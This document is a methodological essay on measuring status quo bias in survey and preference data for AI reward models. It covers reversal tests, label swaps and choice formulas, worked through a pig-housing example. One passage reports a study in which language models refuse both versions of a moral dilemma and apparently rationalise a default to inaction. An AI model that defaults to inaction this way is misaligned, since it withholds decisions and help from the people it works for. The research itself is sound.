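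Both sides can then disagree about how likely an attempt is to go wrong. Bostrom and Ord suspect that people overestimate such dangers, because it is easier to picture what might go wrong with cognitive enhancement than what might go right. But they admit that opponents could accuse them of a bias in favour of the new. The reversal test can't show whose intuitions are right, which is a serious limit for cognitive enhancement because nobody has tried it on the scale Bostrom and Ord imagine. This matters less for pig space, because some farms already give their pigs more than the minimum and a developer can look up what happened.

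Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise. Clarke also thinks they missed one way of meeting the burden of proof, and that they should modify their account of the test and clarify what meeting the burden involves.

People may also oppose a change because they can't tell whether they will personally gain from it. The Knowledge Problem blog post *Status Quo Bias, Policy Change, And Experiment* discusses a model by the economists Fernandez and Rodrik in which people rationally oppose a reform beforehand and support it afterwards. Suppose 45 of 100 farmers know that a new rule would earn them €1,000 each. Of the other 55, ten would also gain €1,000 and 45 would lose €1,000, but none knows which group they are in. Each of the 55 can expect to lose about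 €640 on average, so they vote the rule down. If the government adopts it anyway, the ten who gain join the original 45 in voting to keep it, a majority of 55. Their switch looks like status quo bias but only reflects what they have learned. Asking about overall consequences instead of votes should reduce this problem, though people may still judge the overall effect by what they expect for themselves.

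### Evidence from respondents

No published survey seems to put both directions of the reversal test to respondents. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* (Caviola, Mannino and colleagues, 2014) suggests a study in which people would give their view of cognitive enhancement, think through the reversal test and then say whether they had changed their minds, but the article is theoretical and reports no data. Researchers have tested a different kind of reversal, in which respondents imagine that the new option is already in place. The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry *Reversal test* warns against confusing the two. Success with that method doesn't show that Bostrom and Ord's questions work, because swapping which option already exists is different from proposing a change in the opposite direction.

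The study that Caviola and colleagues suggest would be valuable but hard to interpret. They say that if people's attitudes changed, there would be reason to think that biases had influenced those attitudes. Bostrom and Ord go further and infer that judgments which change after the test were affected by status quo bias before it. But the test is also an argument, and a respondent might change her mind because it made her think of a benefit she had overlooked, or because she guessed which answer the researchers wanted. And someone with a strong bias might not change her mind at all.

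A change of mind may not last, either. In *Systematically analysing the acceptability of pig farming systems*, 1,038 Germans judged several ways of housing pigs, considered how each affected things like animal health, human health, the climate and the price of meat, and then judged the housing again. While considering the trade-offs, they became less certain and adjusted their answers. They gave up good housing more readily for animal or human health than for the climate or a lower price. But their final judgments were not fundamentally different from their first. A developer who used the reversal test in this way should ask the original question again later, preferably after a few weeks.

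### Asking for the ideal figure

Another design, proposed here, doesn't require the developer to choose the size of the step. The developer asks everyone how many square metres the law should require for a 100-kilogram pig. One random group first reads that the present minimum is 0.65, and another gets no figure. Both groups could see the same scale drawings of pigs in pens, since few people can picture 0.65 square metres. If many more answers cluster around 0.65 in the group that saw the figure, the figure has influenced that group's answers.

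Research on pay is the closest precedent. In *Income Inequality Influences Perceptions of Legitimate Income Differences* (2017), the political scientist Kris-Stella Trump found that information about actual inequality in a country affected which income differences people considered legitimate. In one of the experiments, both Democrats and Republicans raised the income differences they called fair, according to the paper's supplemental information. Trump attributes the effect to system justification and other psychological processes that favour existing arrangements.

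But any number can influence an answer, whether or not it describes the status quo. People often estimate a quantity by starting from a number they have just seen and adjusting too little, which psychologists call anchoring. *Attitudes Toward Economic Inequality* (Pedersen and Mutz, 2021) describes the classic experiment, in which people estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. Those who had first seen a high number on a wheel of fortune gave much higher estimates than those who had seen a low one, although they knew the number was random.

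Pedersen and Mutz suspected that anchoring also distorts answers about fair pay. They reanalysed an international survey in which 23,096 people in 40 countries estimated what a chief executive and an unskilled worker earned, and then said what each should earn. Respondents' political position and their view on whether income differences were too large explained only 0.4% of the variation in their ideal ratio of executive to worker pay (on a logarithmic scale). Adding the ratio they believed existed raised this to 47.9%. People who thought the existing ratio was twice as large typically gave an ideal ratio about 47% larger. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but so would a tendency to justify whatever inequality people think exists.

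They also found that some respondents gave an ideal ratio exactly equal to the one they believed to exist, and so appeared to want no change. Yet 58% of these respondents agreed that income differences in their country were too large. Counting answers at the present value can therefore mislead, because a person can give the present number without being satisfied with it. Respondents to the pig survey should also be asked to say in words whether the minimum is too low, too high or about right.

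A third group would help separate anchoring from attachment to the status quo. These respondents would see 0.65 only as an example of how to type an answer ("for example, 0.65") and would not be told that it is the law. Suppose 5% of the group shown no figure answer between 0.60 and 0.70, compared with 25% of those who saw the example and 40% of those who were told the law. Seeing the number would then account for about 20 percentage points, and learning that it is the law for about 15 more. Part of that 15-point difference would still come from people who trusted the legislators to have chosen a sensible figure.

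The result may also depend on the unit people answer in. Pedersen and Mutz warn that people judge the same ratio as larger when it is expressed in large numbers, so they expected answers in dollars and answers in multiples of a worker's pay to imply different ideal ratios. A question about pigs could ask for square metres per animal or for the number of animals in a pen of ten square metres, where the present minimum space per animal allows 15. If answers cluster at the existing rule in one version but not the other, a general attachment to the law is unlikely to be the cause.

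### Questions that don't fit the test

Both designs need a quantity that can go up or down. A developer could use them to ask how long a chatbot's answers should be, or how often it should tell users to see a doctor. They don't work for a choice between straw and slatted floors, because neither is "more" or "less" than the other. Sometimes a developer can rewrite such a question, for instance by asking what share of farms should have to use straw. But many questions in preference data, such as whether a joke is offensive or which of two apologies sounds more sincere, have no natural scale.

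Even a quantity may be able to change in only one direction. A country with no universal basic income in effect pays one of zero, and it can't sensibly pay less. The rarity of local optima isn't good evidence against zero being the best value either, since zero is often best for things like poison in drinking water. To test opposition to a basic income for status quo bias, a developer needs a different method or a different quantity that can both rise and fall, such as the level of existing benefits.

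Some critics object to describing people in terms of quantities. They think the cognitive enhancement example offers a false choice between endorsing enhancement and believing that human nature is already perfect. In their view, someone can reject both, because a human being is not a collection of separate parameters that engineers could improve one at a time. They also think it unfair to make opponents of a speculative technology prove they are unbiased when its supporters haven't shown that it will exist. These are serious objections to using the test on human nature, but they matter less for a legal minimum, which is a number that legislators can change.

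Part of the complaint still applies to pigs. How much space a pig needs may depend on the floor, the number of other pigs and whether it can go outside. A respondent might favour 1.00 with straw and an outdoor run, but reject both 0.55 and 0.75 because she thinks a little more bare concrete wouldn't help the pigs. Her two answers would flag her as attached to the present rule, although she wants to replace the whole system. To find that out, the surveyors would have to ask in the follow-up what else she would change.

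## The double reversal test as a sequence of survey questions

People who reject both more and less space for pigs can often give a reason, such as the cost of rebuilding barns or the risk that a change will backfire. But attachment to the present rule could also distort judgments about whether that reason is strong enough. Bostrom and Ord therefore devised a longer version, the double reversal test, to take such reasons into account.

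### The poisoned water case

In Bostrom and Ord's scenario, a chemical that will cause mild brain damage throughout the population gets into the water supply. Nobody can remove it, and there is no other source of water. Scientists have just developed a safe and affordable gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. Bostrom and Ord think people should surely take the therapy.

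Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. People will slowly recover from the brain damage, and because the therapy is permanent, they will end up more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. They could prevent this by pouring more poison into the water or by having brain surgery, but that would be absurd. If they do nothing, the result will be the same as if they had taken the therapy without being poisoned. Bostrom and Ord argue that if the result is good in one case, it is good in the other.

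The general test is for someone who thinks that raising a quantity and lowering it would both have bad overall consequences. She first imagines that a natural factor is about to move the quantity in one direction, and says whether it would be good to offset this. If she says yes, she then says whether it would be good to undo the offset once the natural factor is about to vanish. If she answers no to this second question, there is "a strong prima facie case" for making the offsetting change even if the natural factor had never appeared. That case stands unless someone can point to a relevant difference between the two situations.

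Undoing the offset can be reasonable. In the height example, people might take growth hormone to prevent everyone from becoming shorter. If the cause of the shrinking then went away, Bostrom and Ord accept that it could be right to stop taking the hormone, because clothes and buildings would still suit the old heights. But someone who opposes slowing ageing would find it harder to justify undoing the offset. She would probably want to slow ageing if pollution were shortening people's healthy lives, and she would hardly tell everyone to start smoking heavily once the pollution cleared.

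### Two meanings of "status quo"

The status quo can mean the present value of a quantity, such as the average level of intelligence, or it can mean whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. *Cognitive bias and how to improve sustainable decision making* lists the default effect, a tendency to favour the option that results from doing nothing, separately from status quo bias.

In most questions about a reform, the two meanings coincide. If nobody changes the pig-space rule, it will stay at 0.65 square metres, so an attachment to the present figure and a reluctance to intervene lead to the same answer. They lead to different answers in the poisoned water case, because people have to act to keep intelligence at its present level. They must stop it from falling while the poison spreads and from rising as the poison disappears.

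### Three questions about hot summers

A survey could tell the same kind of story about pig welfare. Respondents would imagine that summers become much hotter and that the pigs suffer from the heat. Raising the minimum from 0.65 to 1.00 square metre would let them lie apart and cool down, leaving them exactly as well off as they are today. The survey would then ask:

- Would it be better overall to raise the minimum to 1.00 square metre?
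- Ten years later, the summers cool down again. If the minimum stays at 1.00, pigs will be better off than they were before the heat. Would it be better overall to go back to 0.65?
- Now suppose that the hot summers never come. Would it be better overall to raise the minimum from 0.65 to 1.00?

Anyone who answers no to the first question would still get the second, and would be told to imagine that the government raised the minimum anyway. There are eight possible sets of answers.

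| Raise it in the heat? | Go back afterwards? | Raise it without any heat? | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Wants pigs to have more space in any weather |
| Yes | No | No | **Flagged**: accepts the outcome after the heat but refuses to choose it directly |
| Yes | Yes | No | Thinks the present level of welfare is right, or is strongly attached to it |
| No | Yes | No | Wants 0.65 in any weather |
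| No | No | No | Prefers not to intervene |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Contradictory, or misread a question |
| No | No | Yes | Hard to explain, since the pigs need the space most in the heat |
| No | Yes | Yes | Contradictory, or misread a question |

To see how bias can produce the flagged answers, suppose a respondent thinks the extra space would do 50 points more good than harm. She is also attached to the present level of welfare and reluctant to intervene, and each of these counts for 30 points. In the first question, her attachment is a reason to act and her reluctance counts against it, so the total is 50 + 30 − 30 = 50 and she says yes. In the second question, her attachment to the old level counts against keeping the space and her reluctance counts in favour, so the total is again 50 and she keeps it. In the third question, both count against the change, so the total is 50 − 30 − 30 =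 −10 and she refuses.

The test may miss a stronger bias. If her attachment to the present level counted for 90 points and she didn't mind intervening, she would raise the minimum in the heat and lower it again afterwards, since 50 − 90 = −40. She would refuse the direct change for the same reason. Her answers would be consistent, so the test would not flag her. Bostrom and Ord can largely ignore this possibility because hardly anyone would put poison back in the water, but many people might be willing to reduce the pigs' space again.

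### Who has already paid for the space?

The reasons people give for keeping things as they are include transition costs, risk, and person-affecting ethics, which holds that we ought to benefit only those who already exist or who will exist whatever we decide. According to Bostrom and Ord, the double reversal test already takes these reasons into account, because anyone who judges that undoing the offset would be bad, all things considered, must have weighed them.

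This is mostly true of transition costs in their own example. The costs they discuss include redesigning school curricula, rewriting tax codes and changing games that have become too easy. People would face these costs only after the poison fades and they become more intelligent than before, so someone answering the second question has to count them. The only cost people have already paid is the price of the therapy, which is affordable in the story.

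The pig survey is different, because farmers would rebuild their barns during the hot years. Suppose rebuilding costs €150 per pig and the new barns last 20 years. Keeping fewer pigs in each barn costs another €10 per pig each year. A respondent values the extra space at €15 per pig each year in normal weather and €30 in the heat.

Without any heat, the space is worth €5 a year more than it costs to run, or €100 over 20 years. Rebuilding costs €150, so she refuses the direct change. With ten hot years followed by ten normal ones, the space is worth 10 × €20 + 10 × €5 = €250 more than it costs to run, so rebuilding is worthwhile. When the heat ends, the space is still worth €5 a year more than it costs to run, and going back to 0.65 would not recover the €150, so she has given the flagged answers without making a mistake.

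Bram, who would choose 1.00 if farmers were starting from scratch but thinks rebuilding costs too much, could easily answer this way, so the test could flag him even though he isn't biased on Bostrom and Ord's definition. Anna, who has weighed everything and thinks 0.65 is right, might raise the minimum in the heat and would lower it afterwards, so the test would not flag her. Elena, who defends whatever figure is in the law, is biased on that definition. She might accept an emergency measure because nobody is to blame for the weather, then defend the new figure once it was law, and the test would rightly flag her. But if she took the measure as a criticism of her country's farms, she would reject it from the start and the test would miss her.

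Some people may also keep the space because they don't want the money to have been wasted. *Cognitive bias and how to improve sustainable decision making* calls this the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue a course with bad results mainly because of the effort already put into it. Like Bram's reasoning, this isn't status quo bias, but unlike his reasoning, it is a mistake. A follow-up question could separate the two, because Bram would say that keeping the space costs little from now on, while the others would talk about what farmers had spent.

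The philosopher Christian Weidemann thinks the double reversal test is sometimes useful but can cause confusion. For many proposals to enhance human beings, he argues, the practical ethical question may be precisely how the transition costs compare with the benefits. The same is true of a proposal to rebuild every pig barn in Europe. The cost of rebuilding should influence people's answers if a developer wants an assistant to give sensible advice about legislation, but it is a distraction if the developer wants to know how much people value the pigs' comfort.

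Changing the story can remove it. A pen of ten square metres holds 15 pigs at the present minimum. The survey could say that farmers would keep ten pigs in the same pen, without any building work, and could go back to 15 at any time. Pork would cost more while the higher minimum applied, but that would be equally true in the second and third questions. Bram would now favour the direct change, and Elena would probably still refuse it. Alternatively, both questions could be set when the barns are worn out and farmers have to replace them anyway.

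### Risk and the people affected

Risk raises the same timing problem. In the poisoned water case, the dangers of a more intelligent population, such as more destructive weapons, are still in the future when people answer the second question, and they have to take those dangers into account, as Bostrom and Ord say. But the main danger of a higher minimum for pigs is that farming will move to countries with weaker rules, and after ten years of hot summers people would know whether it had. A respondent who imagines that those years went well has evidence in the second question that she lacks in the third. The survey should therefore give her the same forecast in both, for instance that pork imports would rise slightly.

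Person-affecting ethics is less of a problem, at least where the animals are concerned. Farmers usually slaughter pigs at about six months old, so most of the pigs who would benefit from a lasting change have not been born yet, whether the question is about keeping the extra space or introducing it.

But a direct change costs money for farmers who built their barns for 0.65 square metres per pig, while keeping the higher minimum after the heat costs them nothing more. Lowering it could also be unfair to those who rebuilt while their competitors delayed. Someone who cares about who bears the losses can therefore give the flagged answers without being biased toward the status quo. Adding to the story that taxpayers would compensate farmers in full would remove most of this problem.

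### Acting and allowing

Many people think it matters morally that taking space away from pigs means doing something to them, while never giving it to them only leaves them as they are. Bostrom and Ord accept that it may matter, but their argument is only about consequences, and they think it very hard to find a difference in expected consequences that could be decisive. A survey can ask people to consider only consequences, but it can't make them do so. A respondent who feels that it is wrong to take anything away from an animal may refuse to go back to 0.65 even if she thinks the extra space does little good.

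A developer could detect a preference for not acting by changing what happens if nobody acts. Half the respondents would read that the higher minimum stays in force after the heat unless parliament repeals it, and the other half would read that it expires unless parliament renews it. If 80% of the first group and 50% of the second wanted to keep the space, about 30 percentage points would come from a preference for not acting.

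*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design on language models. In one of its dilemmas, a driver has hit a deer, which is badly injured and suffering. In the first version, a friend who knows how to put the deer down humanely is waiting for the driver's instruction, and the question is whether to give it. In the second version, the friend is about to put the deer down, and the question is whether to stop them. Someone with a consistent view about the deer would answer yes to one question and no to the other. Answering no to both means doing nothing each time, although the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second.

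Lee and colleagues put 218 such pairs to eight models, which answered no to both questions in 6% to 55% of cases. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it answered yes to both in 23% of cases, by far the highest rate of that error. A developer who counted only the double refusals would have ranked it the most consistent of the eight, although two others were more consistent overall. The rate of double refusals also depended on which dilemmas were used. The average was about 30% on the 218, which were dilemmas that had drawn opposing answers from a model playing five kinds of moral philosopher. It was about 12% on a random sample of the dilemmas the researchers had left out. The share of flagged answers in a survey about pigs would probably also depend on how controversial the question was.

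They also tried telling the models to imagine the reversed version before answering. This raised the average rate of double refusals, while asking the models for a relevant moral principle first lowered it. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model may lean towards inaction at first and then rationalise that answer. People may not respond in the same way, but the result is a reason to test whether the hot-summer story reduces bias before using it for that purpose.

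### Getting used to a change

By the second question, people have lived with the change for years. Bostrom and Ord consider whether this could explain the difference between the answers in their own example. People who had already taken the therapy might feel less uneasy about becoming more intelligent than people who had just heard the idea proposed. They think this effect is unlikely to be significant, and that it could not possibly be a sufficient reason to oppose enhancement.

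The transition could matter more with pigs. After ten years of a higher minimum, shoppers would be used to higher pork prices and farmers to smaller herds. A respondent might think a direct change would be unpleasant for the first few years and fine after that. The survey could ask her separately whether things would be better ten years after the change and whether the change would be worth the trouble of the transition.

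Direct enhancement might also differ from repairing a poison's damage by setting a precedent for further enhancements. Bostrom and Ord reply that a critic would have to show both that further enhancement was significantly more likely and that it would be bad. They then imagine a series of disasters. Each time, a poison damages people's brains, a therapy makes up for the damage, and intelligence rises when the poison disappears. By the end, people are much more intelligent than they are now. Bostrom and Ord ask whether there is any point at which it would have been better to leave the damage untreated or to prevent the recovery.

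It is hard to name a level of intelligence at which people would want to reverse the latest increase. Almost everyone could name such a point for pigs' space, because a series of heatwaves that each raised the minimum by 0.35 would take it from 1.00 to 1.35, then 1.70, and eventually to the size of a bedroom. The repeated version is useful in a survey because the point at which a respondent first wants to reverse the latest increase shows roughly how much space she thinks is best in normal weather. If that is 1.70, her refusal to go from 0.65 to 1.00 needs explaining. The survey should use the version in which farmers don't have to rebuild anything, since otherwise she might keep increases that she would never have paid for.

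The critics who object to treating a human being as a collection of parameters admit that their complaint about a false choice doesn't straightforwardly apply to the double reversal test. But they think this test shows even more clearly that Bostrom and Ord overlook the importance of history. Bostrom and Ord do mostly set aside the possibility that how a state of affairs came about affects its value. Someone who takes that possibility seriously might accept a rule that her country adopted in an emergency and learned to live with, but reject the same rule if a government imposed it.

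Nebel discusses a related view that it is rational to be biased towards valuable things that already exist. On this view, there could be more reason to preserve spacious pens than to create equally good ones, and the flagged answers would be reasonable. Caviola and colleagues also accept that someone who, on reflection, consciously and stably values the status quo is not making a mistake, although they think the evidence suggests that few people do. The flagged answers are therefore better evidence of status quo bias on Nebel's definition than on Bostrom and Ord's, because Nebel's leaves open whether the bias is irrational.

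### What respondents have to understand

Clarke called the double reversal test "rather complicated" in 2016, and noted that no philosopher appeared to have applied it in a published article or book. No published survey seems to have used it since. The complexity is a practical problem because a respondent who loses track of the story can easily give the flagged answers by accident. Someone who answered all three questions by coin toss would give those answers one time in eight.

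Respondents are most likely to miss that the pigs end up better off than they were before the heat. A respondent who thinks that keeping the space only returns the pigs to normal has not accepted the outcome she refuses in the third question. She must also understand that the higher minimum stays in force when the weather cools, and that the heat changes no costs other than those in the story. After the second question, the survey could ask whether pigs with 1.00 square metre in cool weather are better off, worse off or equally well off compared with pigs before the heat. Before looking at the results, the developer should plan a separate analysis of respondents who get this wrong.

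It would be a mistake to tell respondents in advance that keeping the space and introducing it directly lead to the same outcome. That is the conclusion of Bostrom and Ord's argument, and many people would change their answers to match it. Researchers could point this out at the end and ask respondents to explain any difference between their answers. A respondent who says that the barns were already paid for has misunderstood the version without building work, and her answers should not count as evidence of bias.

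As with the simple reversal test, putting the questions to separate groups would give only a lower bound on how many people hold the flagged combination of views. If 80% of one group would raise the minimum in the heat, 85% of another would keep it afterwards and 70% of a third would refuse the direct change, at least 80 + 85 + 70 − 200 = 35% of people must hold all three views. To flag individuals, the developer has to ask everyone all three questions, with the direct question first for half of them and last for the other half. If far fewer people refuse the direct change after hearing about the hot summers, the story has changed the judgments that the test was supposed to measure.

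## Changing which option is described or preset as the existing one

In a label swap, researchers randomly assign respondents to groups, tell each group that a different option is the existing one, and compare the groups' answers. Each respondent answers only one question, whereas in both reversal tests she has to judge two or three separate changes. A label swap doesn't need a quantity that can rise and fall, so it also works for choices such as straw or slatted floors.

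### Three groups and one question

For the pig-space rule, a survey could describe an unnamed country whose parliament must choose a minimum space for a 100-kilogram pig, either 0.65 or 1.00 square metre. One group reads only this. A second group also reads that the country's law now requires 0.65, and a third reads that it now requires 1.00. The two options are worded the same in every version and appear in random order. The country is unnamed because it would be false to tell Europeans that their own law requires 1.00 square metre, and some of them would know.

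Suppose 70% of the second group choose 0.65, but only 45% of the third group do. The groups differ only in what they read, so unless the difference of 25 percentage points is due to chance, the label caused it. At least 25 in every 100 people would therefore choose whichever figure they believed was the law.

### An extra term in the formula

Let d be the difference between the two rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula. The log odds of choosing A, meaning the natural logarithm of the share choosing A divided by the share choosing B, are then just d. To allow for the label, we add a term k to the reward of whichever option respondents believe already exists:

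- If neither option has a label, the log odds of choosing A are d.
- If A has the label, they are d + k.
- If B has the label, they are d − k.

Let A be the 0.65 minimum. The log odds of choosing A are ln(70/30), or 0.85, in the group that read that 0.65 is the law, and ln(45/55), or −0.20, in the group that read that 1.00 is the law. So d + k = 0.85 and d − k = −0.20, which gives a d of about 0.32 and a k of about 0.52. With no label, the formula predicts that 58% would choose 0.65.

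A reward model trained only on answers from people who believed that 0.65 was the law would learn a gap of 0.85, of which only 0.32 would remain without the label. If the law changed to 1.00, the same people would favour 1.00 by 55 to 45, but the model would still predict that 70% of them prefer 0.65.

If A is the existing option in every comparison, d and k always appear as a sum, so a larger dataset would not help. Varying which option is labelled as the existing one helps a great deal. If a developer pooled equal numbers of answers from the two labelled groups and fitted an ordinary reward model without k, 57.5% of the answers would favour 0.65 and the model would learn a gap of 0.30, which is close to 0.32.

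Earlier choice models have included a term of this kind. In *Response bias in a conjoint analysis of power outages*, Beenstock, Goldin and Haitovsky proposed a way to estimate resistance to change from survey answers. They found a pronounced effect among Israeli households, and its size depended on who was answering.

### Why the group without a label matters

Two labelled groups are enough to calculate d and k if the label adds as much to one option as to the other. We can check this using the group without a label. The assumption holds if about 58% of that group choose 0.65.

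Suppose instead that only 45% do, the same as in the group that read that 1.00 is the law. Then only the label on 0.65 affected people's choices. People like Bram would produce this result, since he chooses 0.65 only when he thinks farmers have already built their barns for it.

If 70% of the unlabelled group chose 0.65, the label on 1.00 would account for the whole difference between the labelled groups. Respondents may have doubted that farmers could afford to give each pig so much room until they read about a country where the law already required it. The labelled results of 70% and 45% can therefore come from transition costs, information about what is feasible, or an attachment to whatever exists. The unlabelled group helps to tell these explanations apart, although a mixture of the first two could still produce the same results as the third.

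### What happened when researchers tried it

For *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree, questionnaires about hypothetical decisions, such as how to divide a road-safety budget between cars and highways. Some students saw the options with no label, and others saw one option described as the status quo. The table gives results for three of the two-option questions. The last two columns show the values from the formula above for the labelled groups.

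| Choice | First option is the status quo | No status quo | Second option is the status quo | k | Predicted share with no status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 budget split over 50–50 | 61% | 46% | 24% | 0.82 | 41% |
| East Coast job over West Coast job | 80% | 74% | 21% | 1.35 | 51% |
| Silver car over red car | 67% | 70% | 62% | 0.09 | 65% |

The budget question fits the formula fairly well. In the job question, labeling the East Coast job as the existing one hardly mattered, but labeling the West Coast job that way cut the East Coast job's share from 74% to 21%. The groups were small, with only 17 to 24 students behind each budget percentage, so the true k for the budget question could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.5.

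Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled all their questions. They estimated that when another option was labelled the status quo, an option's share of choices was 0.83 times what it would be with no label. When the option was itself the status quo, its share would be 17 percentage points higher than that. An even split becomes roughly 59 to 41 in favour of the existing option. Among four equally popular options, the existing one gets 38.5% instead of 25%.

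We would see these results if about 17% of people always took the existing option and everyone else ignored the label. By contrast, a single k that turns 50–50 into 59–41 would give the existing option only about 32% when there are four options. With that k, the label would also matter less when opinion is lopsided. If 90% of people would choose A without a label, moving the label from A to B would lower A's share by about 7 points, compared with 17 points under the pooled estimate. A developer could include some lopsided questions to find out which pattern its own respondents follow. If the difference stays at 17 points, some of them may be like Dirk, who leaves things as they are.

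The status quo label also affected numerical answers. Students acting as a water commissioner decided how much water a town should get in a drought. They allocated an average of 153,000 acre-feet when the previous commissioner had allocated 100,000, and 200,000 when he had allocated 300,000. As with the figure of 0.65 in a question about the ideal minimum, some of this effect could be anchoring on a number.

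Two features of the experiment make the label's effect hard to isolate. The status quo option was always listed first, so students who tended to pick the first option would have seemed to favour the status quo. The wording also changed. Students chose between budget splits such as 60–40 and 50–50 when no option was labelled the status quo, but when one was, they chose between maintaining the present budget and moving a given percentage from one programme to the other. In a survey about pigs, it would be better to keep the options the same and use the description of the country to say which one is the status quo.

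Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with American online workers, 311 in a first round and 316 in a second. They registered their plans in advance, put the options in random order, and checked that participants knew which option was the status quo. They found support for the bias in three of the four questions: the road-safety budget, a choice of investments and a choice of college jobs.

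The effects were fairly large. The odds of choosing each budget split were at least 2.47 times as high when it was the current one as when another split was. The ratios ranged from 1.66 to 3.15 for the investments and from 1.81 to 4.88 for the jobs, though not all were statistically significant. The corresponding ratio in the pig example is 2.85, but that example has only two options. With four equally popular options, the same k would give a ratio of about 2.1.

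The exception was the colour of a new car, the example that Nebel cites. In the first round, no colour was significantly more popular as the status quo than as an alternative to it. In the second, red was significantly more popular as the status quo, but silver was slightly less popular. Xiao and colleagues point out that changing the colour costs a customer nothing and carries little risk. In the budget scenario, where the effect was most robust, participants could suppose that a change would be expensive or that many people had already checked the current split. This suggests that part of the effect comes from sensible guesses about the status quo. But the car may also have been an exception because most people have firm tastes in colours, or because a dealer had imposed the existing colour only two days earlier. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. The pig-space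 question is more like the budget than the car, so a developer should expect a label to matter and not assume that its whole effect is a mistake.

The method also works in a conversation. Pilli and Nallur (2025), in *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, had a chatbot present the budget, investment and job scenarios to 756 people. Some first completed a simple task with the chatbot, and others a complex one. After the simple task, the results matched the earlier studies in two of the three scenarios. The complex task moved the results in the direction Pilli and Nallur had predicted, but the bias was statistically significant in only one case. This is weak evidence that mental effort matters, but it is enough reason to put some label swaps at the end of a long labelling session as well as at the beginning.

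### Two surveys with a group missing

The survey of Californian electricity customers resembles a naturally occurring label swap, because its two groups already had different services. In the two groups, 60.2% and 58.3% ranked their own service first, and fewer than 6% preferred the other group's. If we ignore the other four arrangements on offer and apply the formula, k is about 2.3, more than four times as large as in the pig example.

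The original paper, *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo* (Hartman, Doane and Woo, 1991), presents the status quo as a possible source of serious error in surveys of what people value. But these customers were not randomly assigned to their service. Kahneman and colleagues report that the two groups differed little in income or electricity use, but they can't rule out that customers had got used to frequent power cuts. Someone who already owns a torch and a camping stove has less reason to pay 30% more for reliable power. The k of 2.3 therefore combines attachment to the status quo with whatever else customers had learned from years of good or bad service.

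When researchers can't assign the status quo, they can sometimes study people who don't have one yet. In a study of health insurance at Harvard, Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared employees who had already chosen a plan with those choosing for the first time. The newcomers serve as the unlabelled group, although they may also be younger or healthier than their colleagues.

The German study of pig housing, by contrast, used random assignment but had no neutral group. One group compared other systems with free-range housing, and the other compared them with an indoor system with fully slatted floors. *Systematically analysing the acceptability of pig farming systems* reports that acceptability was higher overall with the free-range reference.

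Two of the systems, an indoor one with straw and one with an outdoor run, were alternatives in both groups. Suppose the straw system scored 5 out of 7 with free-range as the reference and 4.5 with slatted floors as the reference. If a third group, given no reference, scored it 5.5, both references would have made it less acceptable, as status quo bias predicts. If that group scored it 4, both references would have made it more acceptable. Without a third group, the results are consistent with either effect.

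In the three-group design, comparing the two labelled groups would at least have shown that the label mattered, because each option has the label in only one of them. In the German study, neither of the shared systems was ever the reference, so no comparison shows how being the reference affects a system's rating. Most German pigs live in intensive indoor housing, so participants who started with the free-range pictures probably still knew that indoor housing was the usual system.

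### What happens if nobody acts

A researcher can also change the default in a story. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, adapted the trolley case to a self-driving car that must kill either a pedestrian or its only passenger. In their first study, a car that stayed on course would hit the pedestrian. In their second, it would hit a barrier and kill the passenger. Participants clicked on a picture of the outcome they thought the car's makers should program.

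About a quarter of participants sacrificed the pedestrian in each study. The odds of doing so were 0.87 times as high when the default killed the passenger (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.16), which is not a significant difference. In the formula, k is about 0.07 and probably lies between −0.07 and 0.21. An effect as large as the 0.52 in the pig example is therefore unlikely, at least for this dilemma. By comparison, giving people only five seconds to answer roughly halved the odds that they would sacrifice the pedestrian.

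The two studies used separate samples, though, and Frank and colleagues did not randomly assign participants to one default or the other, so a difference between the samples could have hidden a small effect. The choice also required the same click either way, and programming a car to stay on course is as much a decision as programming it to swerve. Neither outcome was an established practice that people might have grown attached to. The result suggests that developers needn't worry much about the direction of the car in such pictures, but they can learn little from it about judgments of laws and customs.

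Since the existing option usually continues if nobody acts, k includes any preference for inaction (omission bias). Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-Quo and Omission Biases*, separated this from a preference for the status quo by using scenarios in which a change would happen unless someone acted to prevent it. People tended to prefer inaction even when it led to change. They also reacted more strongly to bad outcomes that someone had caused by acting, whether or not the action had preserved the status quo. There was no status quo bias in a matching task, where people typically state what would make two options equally good and nobody has to act. Ritov and Baron conclude that omission bias causes at least part of what looks like status quo bias.

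In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov later varied the status quo and the action independently. They report an overall bias towards omissions in most of their experiments. People always judged an act that led to the worse of two outcomes more harshly than an omission that led to it. The difference shrank or reversed when the outcome was the better one.

A developer can separate the two in the pig survey by adding a second term, m, for the option that takes effect if parliament does nothing. In the ordinary version, the existing law stays in force by default, so the label swap measures k + m. In an expiry version, the existing law ends this year and the other figure replaces it unless parliament votes to keep the existing one, so the label swap measures k − m. If the ordinary version gives 0.52 and the expiry version gives 0.10, k is 0.31 and m is 0.21. A negative result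 in the expiry version would mean that respondents cared more about avoiding action than about keeping the existing rule, as Ritov and Baron's respondents did.

### Preset answers

The defaults so far were part of the story, but a survey form can also have defaults, in the form of preset answers. Respondents who leave a preset answer unchanged may agree with it or may not have bothered to change it.

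Krieger and Felder (2013), in *Can Decision Biases Improve Insurance Outcomes?*, tested the effect of a preset answer by comparing three groups. Participants chose among five health insurance policies under which they paid between 0% and 50% of any medical bill, and their earnings depended on the policy they chose and whether they fell ill in the experiment. One group started with full cover, and another with the policy that left them to pay half. Both groups saw their current policy in a box with its button already selected. The third group had no current policy and nothing preselected.

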